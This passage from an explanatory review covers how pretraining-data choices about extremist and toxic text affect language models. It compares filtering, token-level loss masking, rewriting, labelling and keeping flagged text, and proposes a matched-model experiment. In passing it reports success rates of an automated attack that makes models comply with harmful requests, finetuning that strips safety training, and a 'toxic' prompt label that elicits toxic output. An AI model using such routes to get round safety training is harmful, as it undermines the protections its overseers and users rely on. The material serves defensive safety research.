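| C4 only, prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
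| 10% 4chan, prompt asking for respectful text | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model, but at every steering strength it was less toxic. Strong steering also degraded the 4chan model more. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the probability it assigned to the correct next token fell, on average, by nearly half.

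A fairer comparison uses treatments with similar losses, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the C4 model (2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model's toxicity was less than half the C4 model's on ToxiGen but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts. The toxic data therefore clearly helped with statements about demographic groups, but its benefit for toxic language in general is doubtful.

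Adding more 4chan text stopped helping once its share reached about 10%. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, but stayed less toxic than the steered C4 model. Li and colleagues found a similar curve with two common kinds of post-training: supervised finetuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

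| Share of 4chan text | Finetuning: ToxiGen | Finetuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

Including toxic data in pretraining helped a little with finetuning and a lot with DPO. After DPO, the model trained with 10% toxic data was less than half as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts as the C4 model, and its loss was only slightly higher (2.73 against 2.71). These results matter more to model builders than the steering results because finetuning and DPO are standard in post-training.

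Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an algorithm that searches for prompts to make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded against the C4 model on 46% of 200 requests and against the 4chan model on 38.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### From 4chan to extremism

The experiment is good evidence that training on some toxic text can make a small model easier to detoxify, but much weaker evidence that model developers should keep extremist text in their training data.

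One reason is the amount of toxic text. The smallest share of 4chan text tested was 5%, about a hundred times the share of extremist and hateful documents that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate for Dolma (1 in 2,000). The comparison model was also trained on some text of this kind, because C4 contains sites such as VDARE. The experiment therefore compares a little toxic text with a lot of it, whereas a model builder has to choose between a little extremist text and almost none.

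Perspective's scores also limit what the results can show, because Perspective can miss politely worded extremism. Many of ToxiGen's statements express hatred without slurs, which makes them closer to this kind of extremism, but they are single statements about a group and rarely set out a political programme.

All the toxic text came from one anonymous English-language board. Training on it may help a model recognise the racism common on that board but is unlikely to teach the model jihadist vocabulary. Some of the benefit might transfer between ideologies, as it did for de Kock and colleagues. However, they adapted a dedicated classifier and did not pretrain a general-purpose model.

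The models had about a billion parameters and were trained on a tiny fraction of the text that current models use. Larger models have more dimensions in which to separate concepts, so they might need less toxic text, or might gain nothing from more of it. Commercial developers also use longer and more varied post-training than the two methods tested here, which could shrink or enlarge the differences between base models.

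### Knowledge that filtering does remove

Filtering worked better in a different experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about a hazardous area of biology and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which made up 8.4% of the main pretraining corpus.

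The filtered models did little better than guessing on tests that prevented them from comparing the possible answers. Their general knowledge did not suffer noticeably. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens about the subject. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models that relied on post-training safeguards.

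The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues asked why filtering worked here when it had seemed less dependable for toxic text. Besides the 4chan study, they considered *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which combined filtering with rewriting and other changes to the corpus. That combination cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. But when O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of those models, the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful finetuning better than the unfiltered ones, and a prompt full of bad examples could still make them misbehave.

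They speculate that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. A model can learn a precise, specialised fact only from a small set of documents, and if those are missing, it cannot work the fact out from the rest. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge. A model can learn the words and the idea of hostility from novels, news and ordinary arguments, so a few examples are enough to bring the behaviour out. McGuffie and Newhouse saw something similar when three slanted question-and-answer pairs made GPT-3 answer like a QAnon believer.

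The explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and a filter that removed a whole subject, including harmless discussion of it. The toxicity studies removed or added text according to its tone or source. A toxicity filter that missed half of the toxic text could fail for that reason alone, even if toxicity were as easy to filter out as biology. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to filter a subject and a propensity equally thoroughly from the same corpus.

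### Slogans, doctrine and instructions

Extremist text contains both knowledge and propensities, so removing it would probably have different effects on different parts of what a model learns. The table gives predictions based on O'Brien and colleagues' distinction, which nobody has yet tested on extremist text:

| Part of extremist text | Other sources in a corpus | Likely effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
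| Hostility towards a group | Insults and arguments of every kind | Less hostile output unprompted, but examples in a prompt can bring it back |
| Slogans and well-known conspiracy theories | News, histories and fact-checks | Little loss of knowledge |
| Coded vocabulary | Few sources outside extremist forums | Worse recognition of coded posts |
| Detailed doctrine | Scholarship, archives and long quotations | Partial loss, depending on how obscure the doctrine is |
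| Operational instructions | Few ordinary sources | Lasting loss, if the filter finds nearly all of them |

Most of what Mattheis found in Dolma belongs in the upper rows. A filter that removed this kind of text but kept news and scholarship would not produce the ignorance that O'Brien and colleagues achieved, because the model would still learn about the ideology from its critics. Mendu and colleagues counted about three Topical pages on ideological harm in C4 for every Toxic one.

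A builder could also try to remove those pages. In FineWeb, the Toxic and Topical pages for hate and violence and for ideological harm make up at most 6.5% of the corpus, less than the share that O'Brien and colleagues removed. But the model would then train on far less history and journalism about extremism, and would probably be worse at recognising and answering extremist ideas. Wholesale removal makes sense for text that is dangerous mainly because of the precise information in it, such as operational instructions, but much less sense for text about an ideology that a model has to understand in order to criticise.

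### The missing evidence on rebuttal

Nikolaev and Mattheis call it an open question whether builders should remove as much extremist text as possible or keep it in a suitable context. A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that removed extremist text from a pretraining corpus and then measured how well the model recognised extremism or argued against it. Even for toxic text, the effect of removal on a model's ability to argue against it seems to be untested, since neither Longpre and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured it.

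It is unclear whether removing believers' forum posts from the training data makes a model worse at rebutting conspiracy theories. To rebut a theory, a model has to know what its believers claim and which evidence they cite, and their posts contain versions of the argument that a newspaper would leave out. But the facts that refute the theory come mostly from histories, court records and fact-checks, which also summarise the claim, so a model trained on these might rebut it well without having trained on a believer's post.

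The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has measured some of the relevant skills in finished chatbots. Its report *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats with six models, assessed by people and AI systems. Performance varied widely, and Anthropic's Claude did best. But the models also differ in size, training data and post-training, so the ranking cannot show what effect any company's filter had.

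A model's ability to recognize extremist text is easier to measure than its ability to rebut it, but the prompt can hide what the model has failed to learn. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn gave eight open models a definition of antisemitism to use as a guideline. All eight performed better with a prompt that guided their reasoning. A model trained without extremist text might therefore do well when given a definition but badly when it has to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

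### A test with matched models

To find out what removal does to recognition and rebuttal, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their exposure to extremist text. Four versions of one corpus would also show whether a model learns these skills from extremists or from their critics:

| | News, history and criticism kept | News, history and criticism removed |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist text kept | Full corpus | Extremists only |
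| Extremist text removed | Critics only | Neither |

The researchers should replace whatever they remove with harmless documents of similar length and type, so that every model trains on the same number of tokens. They should train at least three models on each version of the corpus, each from a different random starting point, because Longpre and colleagues' single runs left small effects uncertain. They should also repeat the comparison with extremist text at its natural share and at several higher shares, such as 0.5% and 5%. An effect that appears only at 5% would matter little in practice to a developer whose corpus contains 0.05%.

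Li and colleagues needed at most 192 processor-hours for each small model, so twelve would take about 2,300. But these models barely beat guessing on general knowledge, so they are unlikely to write a competent rebuttal. A model like those in *Deep Ignorance* would be more suitable but would need over a hundred times as much computing. Pretraining an existing model further, the method Waight and colleagues used for state media, would take less computing, but the text a model trains on last can have an exaggerated effect.

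The researchers should also keep at least one ideology out of all four versions of the corpus and use it only in the test. For example, they could remove all jihadist text, along with news and scholarship about it, and see whether models trained on white nationalist text recognised jihadist posts better than models that weren't. This would show whether the models had learned something general about extremism or only one movement's vocabulary.

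Each of the four outcomes needs its own task:

| Outcome | Task for the model | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted production | Continue ordinary, neutral openings | Share of continuations that meet a written definition of extremism |
| Knowledge | Explain a text's claim, its target and its coded terms | Accuracy against an expert's answer key |
| Recognition | Label extremist texts, news reports, rebuttals, partisan opinion and rude jokes | Recall, precision and false alarms for each kind of text |
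| Rebuttal | Reply to a specific extremist argument | Expert scores for accuracy and for how well the reply answers the argument |

The recognition task should use prompts with and without a definition. To detect a drop in recall from 80% to 75% reliably, researchers would need about 1,100 extremist texts per model if each model labelled a different set, and probably fewer if both labelled the same texts. They should also count refusals separately.

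To measure how well models rebut extremist text, experts on each ideology should grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. A reply that politely says hatred is wrong should get a low score if it doesn't correct a false claim in the text about crime statistics. The experts should also mark down replies that invent evidence or make the extremist argument more persuasive than the original. A separate group of readers could rate how convincing the replies are, since an accurate answer can still fail to persuade.

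The researchers should test every model before and after the same post-training. Many rebuttals in the post-training data could hide a weakness that pretraining caused. A second round of post-training without the rebuttals would show how much the models depend on them.

If the "critics only" models match the full-corpus models on recognition and rebuttal, a builder can remove extremist text without losing either skill. If they do worse only on coded posts, a glossary or a small labelled collection might make up for the loss. But if the models trained without news, history and criticism write the worst rebuttals, builders should worry most about filters deleting such text by mistake, because models learn to answer extremists from it.

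## Removing, labelling, rewriting or keeping flagged text

Once a classifier has flagged some documents, the builder of a corpus can delete them, change how the model trains on them, rewrite them, label them, or leave them in and rely on post-training. Researchers have compared several of these options by training models, but none of the experiments singled out extremist text. Most of the evidence is therefore an analogy from some other kind of text:

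| Option | What the model trains on | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drop whole sites | Nothing from the listed sites | Counts of extremist sites in Dolma, with no trained models |
| Drop documents above a score | Only documents below the score | Toxicity, harmful requests, biology and medicine |
| Exclude flagged tokens from the loss | The document, without learning to produce the flagged words | Medicine and toxic text |
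| Rewrite | A new version of the text | Toxic sentences, hate speech and harmful web pages |
| Add labels or context | The original with a warning | Toxic text and harmful web pages |
| Keep | The original | 4chan posts and ordinary web text |

### Dropping sites and documents

A builder drops a site by adding one entry to a blocklist. Like a website search, this works best for sites devoted to one ideology, and it misses copies posted elsewhere. The Dolma counts concern extremism directly, but they show only how much text an entry might remove, not how removing that text would change a model.

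Removing documents that score above a threshold can catch text from sites that are on no blocklist, but what it removes depends on the classifier. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API to score the toxicity of a 339-billion-token corpus in samples of 2,000 tokens. Overall, 4.14% of samples scored 0.5 or more, but the share was 18% in BookCorpus2, a collection of books, and below 1% in Wikipedia and research papers. A toxicity threshold would therefore remove a good deal of fiction, probably because characters insult and threaten one another.

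Their results also suggest that builders should replace what they remove. Swapping the toxic samples for harmless ones improved the models' detection of offensive language by 2.5% on average, while dropping the most toxic 2.5% of documents without replacing them reduced it by 8%. One test filtered samples and the other filtered whole documents, so replacement may not explain all of the gap. Removing text does not always harm detection, which improved even when Longpre and colleagues' quality filter removed more than half of C4.

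### Excluding flagged tokens from the training loss

A document may contain one extremist paragraph among twenty harmless ones. Instead of deleting the document, a builder can keep it and stop the model from learning to write that paragraph. Pretraining reduces the model's total loss from predicting each token *x*ₜ:

*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Normally *m*ₜ is 1 for every token. With loss masking, the builder sets it to 0 for flagged tokens, so training no longer rewards the model for predicting them. The model still uses the flagged tokens as context for predicting later tokens. A stricter version, token removal, also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original words.

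In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested both versions on medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to have dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on an educational web corpus and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving related subjects such as biology. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

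The advantage grew with model size. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, the ratio was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Rathi and Radford then tested whether a model without medical knowledge can still learn how to respond to medical questions. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering learned the task poorly, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

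So filtering out a subject does not have to make a model uncontrollable on that subject. But Rathi and Radford explain why this finding may not carry over to toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect unfamiliar words. Toxic text consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless training text, so the model cannot identify it that way. The same is true of most extremist text, apart from its coded vocabulary.

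In another of their tests, simple classifiers fitted to the filtered models could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as before, but did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model filtered in the same way for extremism might learn to refuse the whole subject but fail to distinguish a neo-Nazi post from a jihadist one, or either from a historian's account.

Token filtering also needs a classifier that can identify harmful words. This is feasible in medicine, where terms such as "catheter" mark the subject, and Rathi and Radford's classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on web pages. In an essay advocating ethnic separation, the harm is in the argument rather than in any single token. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. In large models, lowering the threshold made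 up for a weak classifier, but it also somewhat impaired everything else the models learned.

A builder may want a model to understand flagged extremist text without writing it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) designed SLUNG for this purpose in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. Training does not encourage the model to produce high-risk tokens, but the model still has to predict the harmless tokens that follow, which requires using the risky ones. They report that models became better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it.

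This is the most promising result for anyone who wants to keep extremist text, but the method depends on harmless text following the extremist text. A forum thread in which a user rebuts a conspiracy theory gives the model such text to predict, but the model would learn little from a manifesto that stands alone on a page.

### Rewriting

Another way to keep the information in a flagged text is to have a language model rewrite it. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, compared rewriting with deletion. BabyLMs are small models that researchers train on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. Each training run took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for a standard BERT model, so the researchers could afford a control that larger studies usually leave out. Classifiers had labelled 3.39% of the sentences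 in the corpus toxic or hateful:

| Change to the corpus | Stereotype bias | Language performance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 rewrites the toxic sentences | Surprisingly small fall | Slight gain |
| Delete the toxic sentences | Significant fall | Slight loss |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Smaller fall than from deleting toxic ones | The same slight loss |

The last row shows that bias fell because the removed text was toxic, while performance fell because there was less text. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that rewriting reduced bias less because it introduced Llama's own style and biases. Their prompt may also be responsible, since it told Llama to make each sentence non-toxic "without changing its meaning", and a claim that a minority is inferior keeps its meaning when it is worded politely.

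Rewriting poses a serious problem for extremist text. A rewriter that removes slurs but keeps the argument turns an openly extremist post into a borderline one, which is harder for later filters to catch.

The study measured whether models preferred stereotyped sentences to anti-stereotyped ones, which is quite different from extremism. Its models fill in missing words rather than write long passages, so it could not test whether they would produce or rebut propaganda. The researchers plot the results without giving numbers, and they repeated only a separate experiment, on gender balance, with several random starting points.

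Maini and colleagues instead instructed their rewriting model, Llama 3.1, to change the framing. They scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the model rewrote unsafe ones with an explanation of why the content was sensitive. They took the higher score from two classifiers, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. This tradeoff is easier to justify for rewriting than for deletion, because a wrongly flagged page remains in some form.

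For the worst pages, with scores of 4 and 5, they wrote conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those into short moral lessons. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on increasingly rich mixtures and gave each the same kind of post-training, followed by a little further training on maths problems. Finally, they counted how often the models complied with harmful requests:

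| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages with scores of 1 to 3 added | 33.6% |
| Refusal conversations also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues infer that a model never exposed to unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But a filter that keeps only pages with a score of 0 also discards mildly sensitive ones, including much history and journalism. The table has no row for a model trained with only the pages scoring 4 and 5 removed, which would be closer to removing extremist text. The two largest drops after the rewriting step came from adding text that explicitly teaches refusal and ethics, which a builder could do whether or not the harmful originals stayed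 in.

Their printed example also shows that rewriting can remove historical details. The original page, an archive's caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, is historical text that promotes nothing. In the rewritten version, a parent gently explains to a child that some people once did hurtful things to others, and the printed part mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. A builder who rewrites such pages should check that the new text keeps names, dates and places.

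Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, found that simply instructing a model to rewrite toxic text did little to reduce toxicity in models trained on the result. They rewrote a hate-speech dataset and trained existing models further on it. The original GPT2-XL produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 54% of test prompts. (Their abstract gives this figure as 42%, which is the result for a rival method in their table.) Further training reduced this to 48% when the text was rewritten using instructions alone, and to 18% when it was rewritten using their full method. The full method uses a small model trained on hate speech to identify words that a writer of hate speech would favour, and makes the rewriter less likely to choose them.

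The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same classifier, Detoxify, helped to choose the rewritten texts and then scored the models' output. The output also became more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.43 to 0.22. Shao and colleagues warn that rewriting can weaken sarcasm, tone and emotional force. A model needs to recognise these features in real extremist posts. The study doesn't show what rewriting would do in pretraining, because it trained finished models further on a small dataset.

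### Adding labels or context

Labelling keeps the text and adds a description of it. In 2023, Prabhumoye and colleagues added a sentence to the start of most highly toxic samples saying they were toxic, and one to the start of most clearly harmless samples saying they were not. When a prompt began with the "non-toxic" sentence, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic was 61% lower than for an ordinary model, compared with a 17% reduction from filtering.

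By Prabhumoye and colleagues' figures, the sentence in the prompt accounted for 54 of the 61 points of that gain. Without it, the labelled model improved by only about 7%, less than the filtered one. A company that runs a chatbot can add the sentence to every request, but it can't make people who download the model do the same. The researchers also acknowledge that anyone can get toxic text by beginning a prompt with the "toxic" sentence.

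Maini and colleagues developed this idea further. They inserted a warning token at random positions making up 5% of the length of flagged passages, and never put it in safe text. When the model writes, a search procedure can discard the half of the candidate continuations in which the warning token is most likely to come next. When the token was added to all the other changes, the success rate of harmful requests fell to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when the token was used only after pretraining, so a model seems to need it from the start.

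Nobody appears to have tried this with labels for extremism. A builder could mark a page as promoting a particular ideology, or put a historian's introduction before a manifesto. The main weakness is classifier error. If a classifier labels a court report as extremist, the model learns to associate reporting on extremism with promoting it. The model would also learn the classifiers' tendency to over-flag some minority groups.

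### Keeping the text for post-training to handle

The easiest option is to leave flagged text in the corpus and teach the model how to behave afterwards. Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts gives this some support, since including some toxic text in the training data made small models easier to detoxify. However, this approach works only if the effects of post-training last.

Maini and colleagues found that their standard and safety-pretrained models all seemed about equally safe after safety training. After further training on harmless maths problems, the standard model complied with nearly four times as many harmful requests, while the safety-pretrained ones changed little. O'Brien and colleagues later trained versions of these models on harmful material and found no consistent advantage for the safety-pretrained ones. Changes to pretraining data may therefore protect a model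 against accidental damage but not against deliberate attempts to undo them.

A developer who publishes a model's weights has more reason to deal with extremist text before pretraining than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company can repeat its safety tests whenever it retrains the model, but the developer loses that control once the weights are public.

### What builders document and what the EU requires

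Dataset builders seldom explain which of these options they chose for extremist text. FineWeb's pipeline has no filter even for hate speech, and the filter documented for Dolma detects hateful comments, not ideology.

*Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection with a large amount of public-domain text. Its builders filtered it using Celadon, a toxicity classifier for historical documents that Arnett and Jones (2024) introduced in *Toxicity of the Commons*. Scanning errors and old-fashioned language make ordinary filters unsuitable for such documents. Celadon covers nine languages and was trained on 600,000 passages from a public dataset of about two million.

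Celadon takes five minutes to score 100,000 samples, compared with 3.4 hours for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model of similar accuracy. At those rates, a billion samples would take five weeks with Celadon and nearly four years with the Llama model on the same hardware. *Common Corpus* warns that Celadon may not work on web text without adaptation. Celadon was also trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless passages. Toxic passages are much rarer in a real corpus, so a high score there is weaker evidence of toxicity than it was in training.

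The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, the summary includes the main datasets, the most heavily used web domains and a general description of any steps taken to remove illegal content. The summary would help an auditor see whether a large extremist site was among the sources. But much extremist text is legal, and a company can describe its filter without giving a threshold, an error rate or an estimate of how much remains.

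### A worked decision

Suppose a corpus contains 500 extremist documents and 20,000 useful documents about extremism, such as news and history. A filter catches 60% of the extremist documents and wrongly flags 5% of the useful ones. If the builder deletes every flagged document, the corpus loses 300 extremist documents and 1,000 useful ones.

The builder could instead have a stronger model read the 1,300 flagged documents. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the extremist ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the topical ones. Because the check makes deletion more precise, the builder could also afford a looser filter, which catches 80% of the extremist documents and 15% of the topical ones:

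| Procedure | Documents to check | Extremist removed | Extremist left | Topical removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Filter, then check | 1,300 | 270 | 230 | 100 |
| Looser filter, then check | 3,400 | 360 | 140 | 300 |

Adding the check to the original filter saves 900 topical documents and lets 30 extremist ones back in. The looser filter with a check keeps more topical documents and removes more extremist ones than the original filter alone, and the builder has to check only 0.34% of the corpus. The calculation leaves out the other 979,500 documents. If the original filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would remove about 980 more, and a good check would restore most of those.

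The assumed check is better than the one in the Dolma audit, where the expert judged only about half of the confirmed texts to be extremist or hateful. A looser filter also sends harder cases to the check, so the check's error rates would probably rise. The builder should measure those rates on a labelled sample before relying on the table.

Losing even 5% of the topical documents could do harm, because the filter is most likely to flag pages that quote extremists at length. Those pages may be the most useful ones for teaching a model to answer extremists.

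### Removal as a precaution and retention with context

Those who favour removal can point out that deleting every extremist or hateful document would take away only one in 2,000, at the rate Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate for Dolma. A developer can't easily remove a memorised manifesto from a finished model, and can't remove it at all from copies that other people have downloaded. Nobody has shown that models need extremist text, so a cautious developer can leave it out and add it back later if tests reveal a weakness. Rathi and Radford found that a developer could train filtered knowledge back into a model fairly efficiently, which supports that order.

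Those who favour keeping flagged text reply that filtering does harm by wrongly flagging journalism, history and text about minorities. They can add that removal does little to reduce hostility and may make a model worse at recognising coded posts, which a builder could keep by using Wang and colleagues' method.

The two sides disagree most about extremist text that contains no dangerous instructions. Within this category, the precautionary argument for removal is stronger for a complete manifesto with no commentary, because it adds little that scholarship doesn't cover and carries the greatest risk of memorisation. An investigator's archive of leaked chats is useful for teaching a model to recognise extremism, and the builder can add the explanation it lacks. Polite political essays are the hardest case, because classifiers are least reliable on them and a wrong deletion removes legitimate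 opinion.

### What to publish

Outsiders can judge a builder's decision about flagged text only if they know what the filter did. The builder should publish the action taken at each score, along with the details that a prevalence estimate needs, such as the definition, the threshold and the error rates for each genre. Maini and colleagues propose a standard report card for datasets, which shows the spread of safety scores and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens. The card is a useful start, but its phrase counts don't distinguish promotion from criticism, and it would also need the classifier's error rates.

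Examples help readers more than a definition does, and a builder can describe them without reprinting them. These are invented:

| Genre | Published description | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifesto | Complete text by an attacker, with no commentary | Removed |
| Forum thread | One post of forty calls for the expulsion of a minority | Excluded that post from the loss |
| News | Court report that quotes a defendant's threats | Flagged, then restored after a check |
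| Essay | Polite argument for separate ethnic territories | Missed by the filter, found by a reader |
| Archive | Leaked chats from an extremist group | Kept, with an added introduction |

Printing the texts in full, as Nikolaev and Mattheis did with their thirty texts, lets readers check every label, but it also puts the material on another page that crawlers can collect. A list of web addresses would help people find propaganda. A builder can instead publish numerical fingerprints of the removed documents, so that other builders can find near-identical copies in their own corpora. The builder can then give the texts only to researchers who apply for access.
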